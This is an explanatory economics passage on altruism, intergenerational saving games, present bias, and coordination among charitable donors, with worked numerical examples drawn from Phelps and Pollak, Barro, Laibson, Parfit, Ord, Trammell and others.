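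Mutual altruism could explain this, because people who expect to help their relatives have an extra reason to avoid a bad harvest. In Alger and Weibull's model, two equally altruistic siblings each choose how hard to work, and if only one has a good harvest, that sibling can share it with the other. Suppose a good harvest yields 1 and a bad one 0.1, the benefit of consumption is its logarithm, and the effort needed for a probability *p* of a good harvest lowers utility by 0.5 × ln(1/(1 − *p*)).

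| Altruism weight of both siblings | Chance that each has a good harvest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 72% |

As the weight siblings place on each other rises from zero, effort first falls because each can count on being helped. At high weights, the wish to be able to help is strong enough to raise effort again, though not to the selfish level. Even so, at α = 0.5 each sibling has a higher expected material utility, after subtracting the disutility of effort, than a selfish sibling would, because sharing protects them against the worst outcomes. A fall in work or saving therefore doesn't by itself show that family help does harm.

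Evidence on how parents respond to their children's incomes is also hard to interpret. In Becker's one-period model, if a parent who is already giving loses a dollar of income and the child gains it, the gift falls by exactly a dollar. Altonji and co-authors tested this prediction, found a response far below a dollar, and took it as evidence against altruism, as Barczyk and Kredler discuss. But a later life-cycle model by Chu with altruistic parents produces a response close to the one in the data. Parents may therefore be altruistic even if their gifts respond only weakly to income, though a weak response gives their children less reason to stop saving.

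Barczyk and Kredler's simulations suggest that earlier models exaggerated the problem. When they solve the model correctly, using a rough estimate of how incomes vary across two generations, fewer families end up in the Samaritan's dilemma, parents give more of their help early, and recipients save significantly more. These results are predictions, not observations of real families. The model also predicts that children who receive more of their help early will save more, which researchers could test with data on gifts and savings.

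## Generations deciding how much to save

Each generation decides how much of its wealth to consume and how much to pass on, then leaves every later decision to its descendants. A parent who gives last can respond to what a child has done, but nobody can respond to what their great-grandchildren do.

Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, turned this problem into a game. Each generation lives for one period, consumes part of what it inherits and saves the rest, which grows before the next generation receives it. If c₀ is its own consumption and c₁, c₂ and so on are its descendants' consumption, it maximises

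u(c₀) + β[δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + δ³u(c₃) + …],

where u is the benefit that a generation gets from its own consumption.

Phelps and Pollak call the case β = 1 perfect altruism and a lower β imperfect altruism. *Perfect and total altruism across the generations* (Fels and Zeckhauser, 2008) quotes their explanation that a perfectly altruistic generation trades off its own consumption against its children's exactly as it would trade off the consumption of any two later neighbouring generations. This differs from perfect altruism in the sense of α = 1, because with β = 1 and δ = 0.9, a generation gives its children a weight of 0.9 and its tenth generation of descendants only 0.35. With β = 0.5 and the same δ, children get a weight of 0.45 and grandchildren 0.405, so the weight falls by more than half at the first step and by a tenth at each later one.

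### Why every generation saves too little

Suppose the benefit of consumption is its logarithm and wealth grows by a constant factor R. A generation that saves a share s of its wealth W consumes (1 − s)W and passes on RsW. If later generations each save a fixed share, every descendant's consumption is proportional to s, so the generation maximises

ln(1 − s) + β(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) ln s.

The weights on ln s add up to βδ/(1 − δ), so the best choice satisfies

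s/(1 − s) = βδ/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the saving rate is 0.82. Under perfect altruism it would be 0.90. (With logarithms, a generation's best saving rate doesn't depend on the rates that later generations choose.)

Now suppose a generation could pick one rate for itself and everyone after it. The rate would affect each descendant's wealth once for every generation in between, so ln s gets a larger total weight of βδ/(1 − δ)². But the rate would also reduce the share that each descendant consumes, so ln(1 − s) gets a weight of 1 + βδ/(1 − δ). The best common rate therefore satisfies

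s/(1 − s) = βδ / [(1 − δ)(1 − δ + βδ)],

which gives 0.89. The table shows what happens to a fortune of 100 that grows by a quarter each generation before the heirs receive it.

| Generation | Consumption if each chooses for itself (saves 82%) | Consumption under the common rule (saves 89%) | Consumption under perfect altruism (saves 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18.2 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| 4th | 19.4 | 15.1 | 14.2 |
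| 7th | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.3 |
| 11th | 22.8 | 32.0 | 32.5 |

The early generations consume much less under the rule, but they still prefer it because they care about their descendants. The first generation values the rule as much as a 20 percent rise in everyone's consumption. Later generations gain even more, since they also inherit more. Bernheim and Ray (1987) prove that, under certain conditions, equilibrium saving in a broader class of such models is never Pareto optimal in the ordinary sense.

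The difficulty is that the first generation would most like to save 82 percent itself and have every later generation save 90 percent. The second generation would want the same exception for itself, and so would the third.

Legal arrangements may not help much. Laibson's *Hyperbolic Discount Functions, Undersaving, and Savings Policy* (1996) considers someone who gives all their money to one bank, to be paid back as a regular income. They could later borrow against that income from another bank and spend the money early. Heirs could do the same with income from a family trust.

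### The same formula for one person

Laibson applied Phelps and Pollak's formula to a single life, so the players are the same person at different dates, and β is the present bias from the experiments on repeated dilemmas. A person with β below 1 may sincerely plan to save more next year, then want to put it off another year when the time comes.

Present bias is hard to detect from saving alone. Laibson calculates that a person with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99 would, under plausible assumptions, save exactly like someone with no present bias and a discount factor of 0.977. Similarly, the generations in our example save 82 percent, as perfect altruists with δ = 0.82 would. Unlike these generations, perfect altruists have no use for a binding rule. Laibson estimates that people with present bias would give up nine tenths of a year's income to get the government to introduce the best saving incentives.

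People can also restrain their later selves by buying assets that are hard to sell, such as houses and pension funds. Laibson reports in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* that such assets made up over two thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994. This is weak evidence that people want to commit themselves, since they have other reasons to own houses and pensions.

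### Families that act as if they lived forever

In 1974 the economist Robert Barro described families with no such conflict. Each parent cares about their own consumption and their child's utility, which includes the child's concern for the grandchild, and so on. If U₀ is the parent's utility and U₁ the child's, then

U₀ = u(c₀) + δU₁ = u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²U₂ = u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …

This is Phelps and Pollak's formula with β = 1. Although everyone is short-lived, the family behaves like one person who lives forever and discounts at a constant rate.

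Barro used this to argue that government debt may have no effect on what people consume. Suppose Ann has $100,000, her son Ben will have $20,000, and there is no interest. As in the last section, she wants him to have 50 cents for every dollar she keeps, so she leaves him $20,000. Now the government cuts Ann's taxes by $10,000, borrows the money, and later taxes Ben $10,000 to repay the debt. Ann leaves him $30,000 instead, and both consume as much as they would have without the tax cut.

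The argument fails if Ann doesn't want to leave a bequest. If Ben will have $80,000, that is already more than she would choose for him to have. She would like to take some of his money but can't. The debt moves money from him to her, so she spends the whole tax cut.

Ben may also change his behaviour to attract help, as in the Samaritan's dilemma, and the family then no longer acts like one person. If people also care about other families' descendants, each family can leave some of the saving to the others, so together they save too little.

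Laibson argues that government debt should matter even to someone who lives forever, if they have present bias. Such a person may have locked away their savings to stop themselves from spending them right away. A tax cut puts cash in their hands, and they spend more of it than they would have planned to.

### Caring about descendants' consumption or their utility

The parents in Barro's model care directly only about the next generation. People usually care about their grandchildren too, and not just because their children do. This direct concern creates a present bias, even if nobody discounts their own family's wellbeing in an unusual way.

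Suppose a grandmother gives her son's utility a weight of 0.45, and each later generation's utility 0.45 times the weight of the one before. Her granddaughter's consumption then matters to her in two ways. It matters directly, with a weight of 0.45², and through her son's utility, with a weight of 0.45 × 0.45. The total is 0.405. A great-grandchild's consumption reaches her by four routes, each with a weight of 0.45³, and the number of routes doubles with every further generation. (Concern here runs only from older to younger people, so there is no loop as there was with Romeo and Juliet.)

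Sáez-Martí and Weibull (2002) prove in *Discounting and Future Selves* that if the weights on utility fall by a constant factor *a*, then β = 0.5 and δ = 2*a*. The grandmother therefore has the same preferences as the generations in our saving example. The table compares her with a Barro parent who gives the child's utility the same weight.

| | Cares directly about the child only | Cares directly about every descendant |
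|---|---|---|
| Weights on utility (child, grandchild, great-grandchild) | 0.45, 0, 0 | 0.45, 0.20, 0.09 |
| Resulting weights on the benefit of consumption | 0.45, 0.20, 0.09 | 0.45, 0.41, 0.36 |
| β and δ | 1 and 0.45 | 0.5 and 0.90 |
| Saving rate with logarithms | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Galperti and Strulovici (2017), in *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism*, conclude that Phelps and Pollak reversed the relationship, because a β below 1 reflects deeper altruism than β = 1. This holds for the two parents in the table, since the second cares more about every generation after the first and saves much more. But β alone doesn't measure how altruistic someone is. A Barro parent who gives the child's utility a weight of 0.9 has β = 1, cares more about every descendant's consumption than the grandmother does, and saves 90 percent.

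Galperti and Strulovici also prove that present bias follows whenever each generation cares directly about the utility of all later ones, even if their concern doesn't take this simple form. For example, the grandmother wants her son to give up a unit of benefit if his daughter gains at least 0.45/0.405, or 1.11 units, but he is willing to do so only if she gains at least 1/0.45, or 2.22 units. The grandmother would do the same in his place, so they disagree even though they have the same values and neither is being irrational. Galperti and Strulovici think this weakens the case for treating such inconsistency as a mistake that governments should correct.

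In the simplest version of their theory, the weight on the utility of descendants *j* generations ahead is γaʲ, which gives

β = γ/(1 + γ) and δ = (1 + γ)*a*.

γ can be interpreted as how vividly people imagine the wellbeing of future generations. If γ rises from 1 to 1.1 while *a* stays at 0.45, β rises from 0.50 to 0.52, δ from 0.90 to 0.945, and the saving rate from 0.82 to 0.90.

Fels and Zeckhauser claim that people who care about their descendants' total utility cannot be perfectly altruistic in Phelps and Pollak's sense. Sáez-Martí and Weibull disagree, and the parents in Barro's model are a counterexample. The claim depends on Fels and Zeckhauser's assumption that people give some direct weight to every later generation.

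Some preferences that look kind when described in terms of consumption imply a negative weight on a descendant's utility. Suppose Ann gives her son's consumption a weight of 0.5 and later generations' consumption no weight, as in some models of saving. If we describe her as caring about her son's utility, which includes his concern for his own child, she must also put a weight of −0.25 on her grandchild's utility to cancel out that concern. Sáez-Martí and Weibull call this spite. They prove that it doesn't occur if the discount factor from each generation to the next never falls as we look further ahead.

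They also consider people with a short planning horizon. If Ann gives a weight of 0.6 to her child's utility, 0.36 to her grandchild's and none to anyone else's, she still cares about everyone's consumption, because her child and grandchild care about later generations. She even gives her grandchild's consumption more weight than her child's, 0.72 against 0.60.

All these results assume that every generation has the same preferences. Millner (2016) finds that the derivations of both β = 1 and β < 1 no longer hold when people differ in how altruistic they are. But people who respect their descendants' preferences still agree on how to discount utility in the long run, however altruistic they are.

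A government could also count each generation's utility separately, instead of taking the first generation's point of view. Galperti and Strulovici show that if the government gives each generation's utility δ(1 − β) times the weight of the previous generation's, it discounts consumption at the constant factor δ. In our example, the multiplier is 0.45 and the government would save 90 percent.

### Can descendants enforce a saving rule?

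A generation can't bind the next one, but the generations might all follow a saving rule because breaking it would lead later generations to save less. Suppose the rule is that each generation saves 89 percent if all earlier ones did, and 82 percent if any of them saved less.

The threat is credible because saving 82 percent is each generation's best choice once it can no longer influence what later generations save. The threat also deters generations from breaking the rule. One that breaks it can do no better than save 82 percent itself, and its descendants then do the same. This is what would happen without a rule, and that generation prefers the outcome under the rule.

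On Povey's island, altruism made punishment milder because the person punished cared about the people who gained from it. Between generations, altruism makes punishment possible, because the generation that broke the rule is dead by the time anyone reacts and can be deterred only if it cares about its descendants.

Two generations of low saving are enough to deter a generation from breaking the rule, so an endless collapse in saving isn't necessary. Breaking the rule raises a generation's utility by 0.13. If the next generation alone also saves 82 percent, the offender loses 0.12, which isn't quite enough to deter it. With two generations of low saving, it loses 0.22. The first of these two slightly prefers carrying out the punishment to returning to the rule at once, because it gains more from its own lower saving than it loses from its successor's. The second has even less reason to object.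 This makes the threat more robust than grim trigger, which both players would like to call off.

The same reasoning also supports many other rules. With these numbers, generations could enforce any common rate between 82 and about 94 percent, including rates that everyone thinks are too high. Laibson notes that Phelps and Pollak's game has a continuum of equilibria when it goes on forever. He proves that only one equilibrium remains when there is a known last generation, so such threats can't work in that case.

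As on Povey's island, everyone would also need to know who had broken the rule. This could be hard for a real family or country, because a fortune can shrink after a war or a bad investment, and the heirs might not be able to tell such a loss from overspending.

### What a present government can do

A government that wants its successors to save more faces the same problem, though it represents people of different ages. Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2014), in *Second-best national saving and growth with intergenerational disagreement*, show that this mix of ages can reverse the bias. In their main model, individuals live for two periods and are perfectly altruistic towards the next generation in Phelps and Pollak's sense, but young people don't care about the old. Each government maximises a weighted sum of the utilities of everyone alive.

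The young and the old both care about future consumption, but only the old care about what the old consume today. A government that adds up their utilities therefore gives today's consumption too little weight. If δ is 0.9, the benefit of consumption is its logarithm, and young and old count equally, the government behaves as if β were 1.38. It saves 93 percent of the country's wealth but would like later governments to save only 90 percent.

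Such a government would welcome a law binding its successors, but the law would lower growth and leave later generations poorer. When people are also imperfectly altruistic towards future generations, the two biases push saving in opposite directions, and the stronger one determines whether saving is too low or too high. Giving present governments more power to make commitments therefore does not always benefit future generations.

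One open question in the Global Priorities Institute's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) is which commitment devices could lead an impatient government to act as if it valued the future more. The agenda cites the economist Antonio Rangel, who proposed linking investments in the future, such as protecting the environment, to pensions.

Suppose each generation of workers can pay 1 to protect the climate for the next generation and 2 towards the pensions of retired people. The pension is worth 5 to the retired, who have no other income. Workers pay pensions only to people who made both payments when they were working, and lose their own pensions if they break this rule. Even selfish workers will then give up 3 now to get 5 later if their discount factor is above 0.6. Without the pension, they would pay nothing for the climate. Unlike the generations in Phelps and Pollak's game, these workers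 are still alive when their successors respond.

Technology can influence later governments without any threat. Suppose the next government will choose between wind power, which costs it 5, and coal, which costs it 2 and does damage of 4 to the generation after it. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, it gives that damage a weight of 0.45, so it counts coal's cost and damage together as 3.8 and chooses coal. Today's government would prefer wind because it gives the two later generations nearly equal weights, 0.45 and 0.405.

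Research that lowered the cost of wind power to 3.5 would change the next government's choice. Today's government would spend up to 0.945 on this research. If the next government were going to choose wind anyway, the same research would be worth only 0.675. A government that expects its successors to care too little about the climate may therefore have more reason to pay for clean technology, provided the technology becomes cheap enough to change their choice.

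### An experiment with successive groups

In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2014, Oliver Hauser and co-authors tested whether people will leave a resource for others. Groups of five took turns using a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If a group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group. Otherwise, later groups got nothing.

When members decided individually, the pool almost never lasted. Most of the damage came from a minority who took far more than a sustainable share. If one member takes 20, the other four can take only 7.5 each, instead of 10, without exhausting the pool.

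A member needs little altruism to save the pool if everyone else does their part. Taking 10 units instead of 20 gives up 10, and the next group gains at least 50, so an altruism weight of 0.2 is enough if there is sure to be a next group. But if the others have already taken too much, holding back helps nobody. Even people who care about the next group may therefore take the maximum if they don't trust the rest of their own group.

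In another version of the experiment, groups voted on how much each member would take, and everyone received the median of the five votes. Three people who wanted to preserve the pool could then overrule two who didn't, and groups consistently sustained it. Voting worked only when the result was binding on every member.

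## Donors with different values or different patience

Perfect altruists with identical values can fail to coordinate, but they always agree about which outcome is best. Equally unselfish people can disagree about this if they value different things.

Suppose Ann and Ben each have 10 units of money to donate, and neither wants to keep any of it. Both think the best cause is a clinic, which can use only 10 units. Ann's second choice is a school and Ben's is a forest. Each donor values a unit of money at 3 if it goes to the clinic, 2 if it goes to their own second choice and 1 if it goes to the other donor's second choice.

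| Who funds the clinic | Value to Ann | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | 40 | 50 |
| Ben alone | 50 | 40 |
| Each pays half | 45 | 45 |
| Nobody | 30 | 30 |

Each donor would rather fund the clinic alone than see it get nothing, but likes it best when the other pays, so this is a game of chicken. Any split of the clinic's 10-unit bill is an equilibrium, and moving one unit of the bill from Ann to Ben raises her payoff by 1 and lowers his by 1. They are therefore bargaining over a fixed total, although neither wants anything for themselves.

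The two donors can also end up with the worst outcome, in which the clinic gets nothing. If each must give all or nothing and the clinic wastes anything above 10, there is an equilibrium in which both donors randomise and the clinic gets nothing 44 percent of the time.

### The giver's dilemma

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described this problem in *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014). If two donors are each willing to fill a charity's funding gap, each has a reason to hide their plans and wait for the other to give. Donors can also give too soon. *Philanthropic coordination*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two donors who each give to their second choice immediately, expecting the other to fund their shared favourite, which then gets nothing.

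GiveWell faced the dilemma with Good Ventures, a foundation that expected to give slightly more that year than all of GiveWell's individual donors combined. If Good Ventures had waited until the end of the giving season and then topped up each charity to a target, it would have given a charity $100 less for every $100 that individuals gave it. Individuals would then have had no real say in which charities got more, so Good Ventures announced its grants before the season began.

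In a second case, a donor planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor's maximum was $8.3 million. If GiveWell had fully adjusted for the gift, it would have directed $1 million less to SCI, and the total would have stayed at $6.3 million. If the donor had kept the plan secret, the total would have been $7.3 million. GiveWell chose a target halfway between these totals, $6.8 million, so half of the gift added to SCI's funding and half replaced other money.

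### Splitting and matching

Karnofsky's ideal solution is for the two donors to be honest and split the gap equally. In our example, this gives each donor 45. But if Ben lies and convinces Ann that he prefers the forest to the clinic, she will fund the clinic alone and he will get 50.

Splitting is also harder to apply when one donor is much richer. Hoffman argues in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* that Good Ventures' fair share depends partly on how much larger it is than the other donors. Hoffman also thinks it is needlessly adversarial to hold money back from a good charity before other donors have tried to exploit the foundation. According to an update to GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), Good Ventures changed its approach from 2016, setting a budget for GiveWell's top charities that didn't depend on the size of their funding gaps.

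Another remedy is matching, which Karnofsky discussed with an economist in *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016). Suppose Ann offers to match Ben's gift to the clinic, up to 5 units, and says she will otherwise give everything to the school. If Ben believes her, he gives 5. But if he has already given all his money to the forest, Ann would rather fund the clinic alone, for a value of 40, than carry out her threat and get 30. Like a parent in the Samaritan's dilemma, she cares too much about the result to refuse to help.

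Donors can settle some disagreements without bargaining. In a reply to Karnofsky's post, Michelle Hutchinson suggests that donors with similar values should pool their information, let one of them fund the cause they all favour, and choose the next cause together. This would work if Ann and Ben disagreed only because they had seen different evidence about the school and the forest. If they have different values, they may still disagree however much evidence they share.

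### Moral trade

Suppose Ann and Ben have split the clinic's bill and have 5 units left each. Both also value a library at 1.8 per unit. If both give to the library, each values the result at 18, compared with 15 if Ann funds the school and Ben funds the forest. But Ann would get 19 if she funded the school while Ben funded the library, and only 14 if she funded the library while Ben funded the forest. They are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, even though both are completely unselfish.

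They could solve it by agreeing to both fund the library. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) uses the term "moral trade" for trade that differences in people's moral views make possible. In one of his examples, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. He becomes a vegetarian in return for her giving 1 percent of her income to fight poverty, and both think the world is better for it.

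Even people with opposite aims can trade. In another example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. They agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. This can make sense even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca would then value the two planned gifts together as much as $500 to her side, so she should accept if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her side.

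A website called Repledge tried to organise such trades between Republican and Democratic donors before the 2012 US election. It would have cancelled opposing donations and sent the money to charities, but it closed before any trades took place, presumably because of legal doubts.

The main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria can't easily check what Paul eats, though they could check on each other occasionally and end the deal if either cheated. It is harder to know what each would have done without the deal. If Paul was about to become a vegetarian anyway, Victoria's money doesn't help animals. Ord calls this problem counterfactual trust and notes that contract law can't solve it. Short agreements between friends reduce the problem, but would be hard to expand into a large market.

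Moral trade could also encourage bad behaviour. Someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay them to stop. Ord replies that people would stop offering such trades if they believed the offers made things worse overall. This reply seems too optimistic when many people make offers independently, because each buyer might gain from their own trade while slightly increasing the incentive to behave badly, which makes things worse for everyone else.

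### Parents who put their own children first

The donors above disagreed about which causes matter. People who accept the same moral rule can also come into conflict if it requires each of them to look after someone different.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines two strangers who can't communicate. Each has four children in mortal danger and can save either one of their own or three of the other's. Six children live if both save the other's, but only two if both save their own. The payoffs T, R, P and S, measured by how many of a parent's own children survive, are 4, 3, 1 and 0, so parents who care only about their own children are in a prisoner's dilemma.

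Both altruism thresholds are 1/3 here, so a parent who values a stranger's child more than a third as much as their own will save the three, whatever the other parent does. But according to what Parfit calls common-sense morality, parents ought to give their own children priority, and if everyone successfully does this, everyone's children do worse. Parfit calls such a theory "directly collectively self-defeating", and points out that lawyers who each put their own client first can face the same problem. The conflict comes from giving someone priority, whether oneself or somebody else.

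Parfit proposes that when this happens, everyone should ideally do what would make all their children better off. If some people won't cooperate, each person should still contribute as long as enough others do. Suppose each of ten parents can either spend a sum to benefit their own child by 10 or give it to a school fund that benefits each of the ten children by 3. Four contributors are enough to leave their own children better off than if nobody contributed, with 12 each instead of 10. The other six children get 22 each. Contributing is still a sacrifice, because a contributor's child would get 19 if that parent alone withdrew.

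Parfit's rule turns the dilemma into a coordination problem. Under the rule, if every parent expects at least four contributors, they must all contribute, but if they expect fewer, they may all keep their money.

Parfit accepts that parents who love their children may be unable to let one die to save three others, and he thinks it is generally better that parents love their children. The rule is easier to apply to school funds, or to governments that each put their own citizens first. In a review of the book, Adams (1989) rejects the claim that common-sense morality fails in its own terms. A defender of common-sense morality could say that it is meant to guide each parent's choices, not to show a group how to get the best result. Parfit answers that the aims of common-sense morality matter, and that in these cases every parent achieves their own aims less well.

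### The true prisoner's dilemma

Many readers struggle to accept the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma because they feel some sympathy for the other prisoner. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky (2008) restores the conflict by replacing the other prisoner with a being that feels no pleasure or pain and wants only to increase the number of paperclips in its universe. Humans need a substance to cure a fatal disease, and the other player can turn the same substance into paperclips. The two sides will never meet again.

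| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | No lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives, no paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Defecting saves a billion more lives whatever the other player does, and seems to harm nobody. An altruist who cares about other people's wellbeing has no reason to value the paperclips. But if both sides defect, humans save 1 billion lives when they could have saved 2 billion.

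Yudkowsky's example is the same game as the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but its payoffs are easier to believe because readers would really prefer to defect alone. He still thinks rational players can sometimes cooperate, if each will do so only when it expects the other to.

Most real disagreements are milder. Ann values the forest less than Ben does, but she still values it, so concern for his goals can narrow the gap between them.

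### When only patience differs

Suppose two donors agree about which cause to fund but disagree about when to fund it. Each has 1 unit of money to spend now or later, and savings earn no interest. The benefit in each period is the logarithm of their combined spending in that period. Ann weights the two periods equally, while Ben gives the present twice as much weight as the future.

Ann and Ben have 1 unit of money each. Ann wants their combined spending to be 1 now and 1 later, while Ben wants it to be 4/3 now and 2/3 later. In equilibrium, Ben spends all his money now and Ann saves hers for later. This gives the split Ann wants, because Ben has no more money to spend now.

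| Ben's money | Ann's money | Spending now | Spending later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, Ben gets exactly what he wants. Ann saves her 0.5, and Ben saves only the 1/6 needed to bring later spending up to 2/3. If she spent her money now, he would save more of his, and the totals would be the same. Her timing matters only when she has more than Ben wants to leave for later.

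A rule that forces donors to spend early can therefore help the impatient side. Suppose Ann and Ben each have 1 unit, and the law makes Ann spend half of hers now. Ben then saves 1/6 of his, so total spending is 4/3 now and 2/3 later, which is Ben's ideal split instead of Ann's.

With more periods, Ben can also take advantage of Ann's patience. Suppose there are three years, Ben has 2 units, and Ann has 1. Ann weights the years equally, while Ben weights them 4, 2 and 1.

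| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fix their plans in advance | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both decide year by year | 1.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| A plan both would prefer to the second row | 1.64 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

When they decide year by year, Ben spends more at the start because he knows Ann will make up part of the shortfall in year 2. If he saved more for year 2, she would give less then and keep the money for year 3. Both would prefer the plan in the last row, but Ben has no reason to follow it unless Ann promises not to cut her own spending in year 2.

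### Trammell's model of patient donors

In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), the economist Philip Trammell develops these ideas in a more general model. He assumes that donors have fixed budgets, all fund the same good forever, and can invest any money they don't spend. Each donor has a constant discount rate, but the rates differ between donors.

In the simplest versions, impatient donors do all the early spending and patient donors do all the later spending. Suppose the benefit of spending is again logarithmic and both donors fix their plans in advance. If the impatient donor has a budget B and a yearly discount rate i, and the patient donor has a budget b and a rate p, the patient donor starts spending after

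ln(1 + iB/(pb)) / i years.

With rates of 5 and 1 percent and equal budgets, this is 36 years. If the patient donor has only 1 percent of the money, it is 124 years.

Trammell finds that patience can be especially valuable to a donor with a small share of the money. In our example with a 1 percent share, waiting rather than spending on the impatient donor's schedule is as great an improvement, by the patient donor's standards, as tripling everyone's spending at every date. This is because impatient donors leave so little for the distant future that a small fund can eventually make a large difference.

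Impatient donors, like Ben in the three-year example, have what Trammell calls a "first-mover advantage". When donors can respond to everything that has happened so far, the model has many equilibria, and donors avoid waste in some of them. Each of the other versions Trammell considers has only one equilibrium, which is inefficient.

Trammell applies the model to laws that would make charitable funds pay out a minimum amount. Keeping money in such a fund could be a sensible response to other donors' impatience, although critics see it as a failure to give. The model doesn't show that any particular fund is waiting for this reason.

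Its advice also depends on a fund surviving for a very long time. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris 2020), Trammell says that even a patient donor's discount rate should include the risks of human extinction, of the fund losing its original values, and of someone seizing its money. If these risks came to 5 percent a year instead of 1 percent, a donor would have much less reason to wait.

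*Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection. If donors gave $10 billion to poor people today, the recipients could invest it themselves at 7 percent a year and have $8.68 trillion after a century. If they would rather spend the money sooner, a donor who wants to respect their wishes has a reason to let them. But the objection is weaker for a donor who cares equally about people not yet born, since today's recipients may give those people less weight.

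### Do donors crowd one another out?

If donors care only about how much a cause receives in total, one person's gift should often lead others to give less. Economists call this crowding out. In a laboratory experiment published in 1993, James Andreoni taxed subjects and put the money into a public good. Each dollar of tax reduced voluntary contributions by about 71 cents. Pure altruists would have cut their contributions by the full dollar, so the subjects probably also felt some warm glow.

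A 2011 study of American charities by Andreoni and Abigail Payne found that each dollar of government grants reduced private donations by about 75 cents. This happened mainly because charities did less fundraising after receiving a grant, not because donors chose to give less.

A large private gift can even encourage others. Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul tested this with letters asking for donations to a project run by the Bavarian State Opera. The average gift was €74 when the letter mentioned no other donor, €132 when it said that a donor had already given €60,000, and €92 when it said that the donor would instead match each gift one for one. Announcing the gift outright raised more for this project than using it as a match. A large gift may reassure people that a project is worthwhile, while a match lets them reach the same total with less of their own money.

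The order of giving also affects the total. *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian, 1990) studies people who give in turn and also value money for themselves. If the person who likes the good most moves first, they may give nothing and leave the other to pay, so the total is lower than if both gave at once. Andreoni and co-authors later tested this and found that contributions were lower when people gave in turn, but that the two players contributed almost equally. Second movers were unwilling to pay unless the first had paid, which removed most of the advantage of moving first.

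### Mechanisms for coordinating donors

Researchers have recently looked for rules that give donors a reason to be honest. *Coordinating Charitable Donations with Leontief Preferences* (2023) studies donors who want to fund several charities in fixed proportions. Extra money for one charity is worth nothing to such a donor unless the others get more as well.

Suppose Ann wants equal funding for the clinic and the school, while Ben wants equal funding for the clinic and the forest. Each has 10. If they ignore each other and split their money equally, the clinic gets 10, and the school and the forest get 5 each. The mechanism gives 6.67 to each of the three, so both donors are better off. If Ben claimed to care only about the forest, all his money would go there and the clinic would get only 5 from Ann, so he would be worse off than if he told the truth.

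The paper proves that neither individuals nor groups can gain by misreporting what they want. It also proves that donors can approach the same outcome without a central organiser if they take turns choosing the best use of their own money. But both proofs depend on donors wanting causes funded in fixed proportions. In the giver's dilemma, Ann and Ben will substitute one cause for another, which is why Ben could gain by hiding his interest in the clinic.

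Another approach is to discourage donors from waiting. Some crowdfunding schemes offer contributors a refund and a bonus if a project misses its target, but people may still delay until just before the deadline. *Analyzing Crowdfunding of Public Projects Under Dynamic Beliefs* (Damle and Gujar, 2024) studies a scheme of this kind in which people's beliefs about the project's chances change randomly over time. It proves that the project is funded in equilibrium and that, under certain conditions, people contribute as soon as they arrive. These results are theoretical, and real contributors may not respond to the incentives so precisely.

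Coordination is harder still when the recipient can shift its own money between purposes. Suppose Ann gives a council 10 units for its libraries, and the council cuts its own library budget by 10 to repair roads, so her gift has in effect paid for roads. *Fiscal Commitment and the Additionality of Philanthropy* (2026) models donors who have different purposes, foresee such changes, and care about the services people actually receive. A binding promise to maintain the library budget would protect Ann's gift, but would also stop the council from moving its own money if the roads became more urgent.
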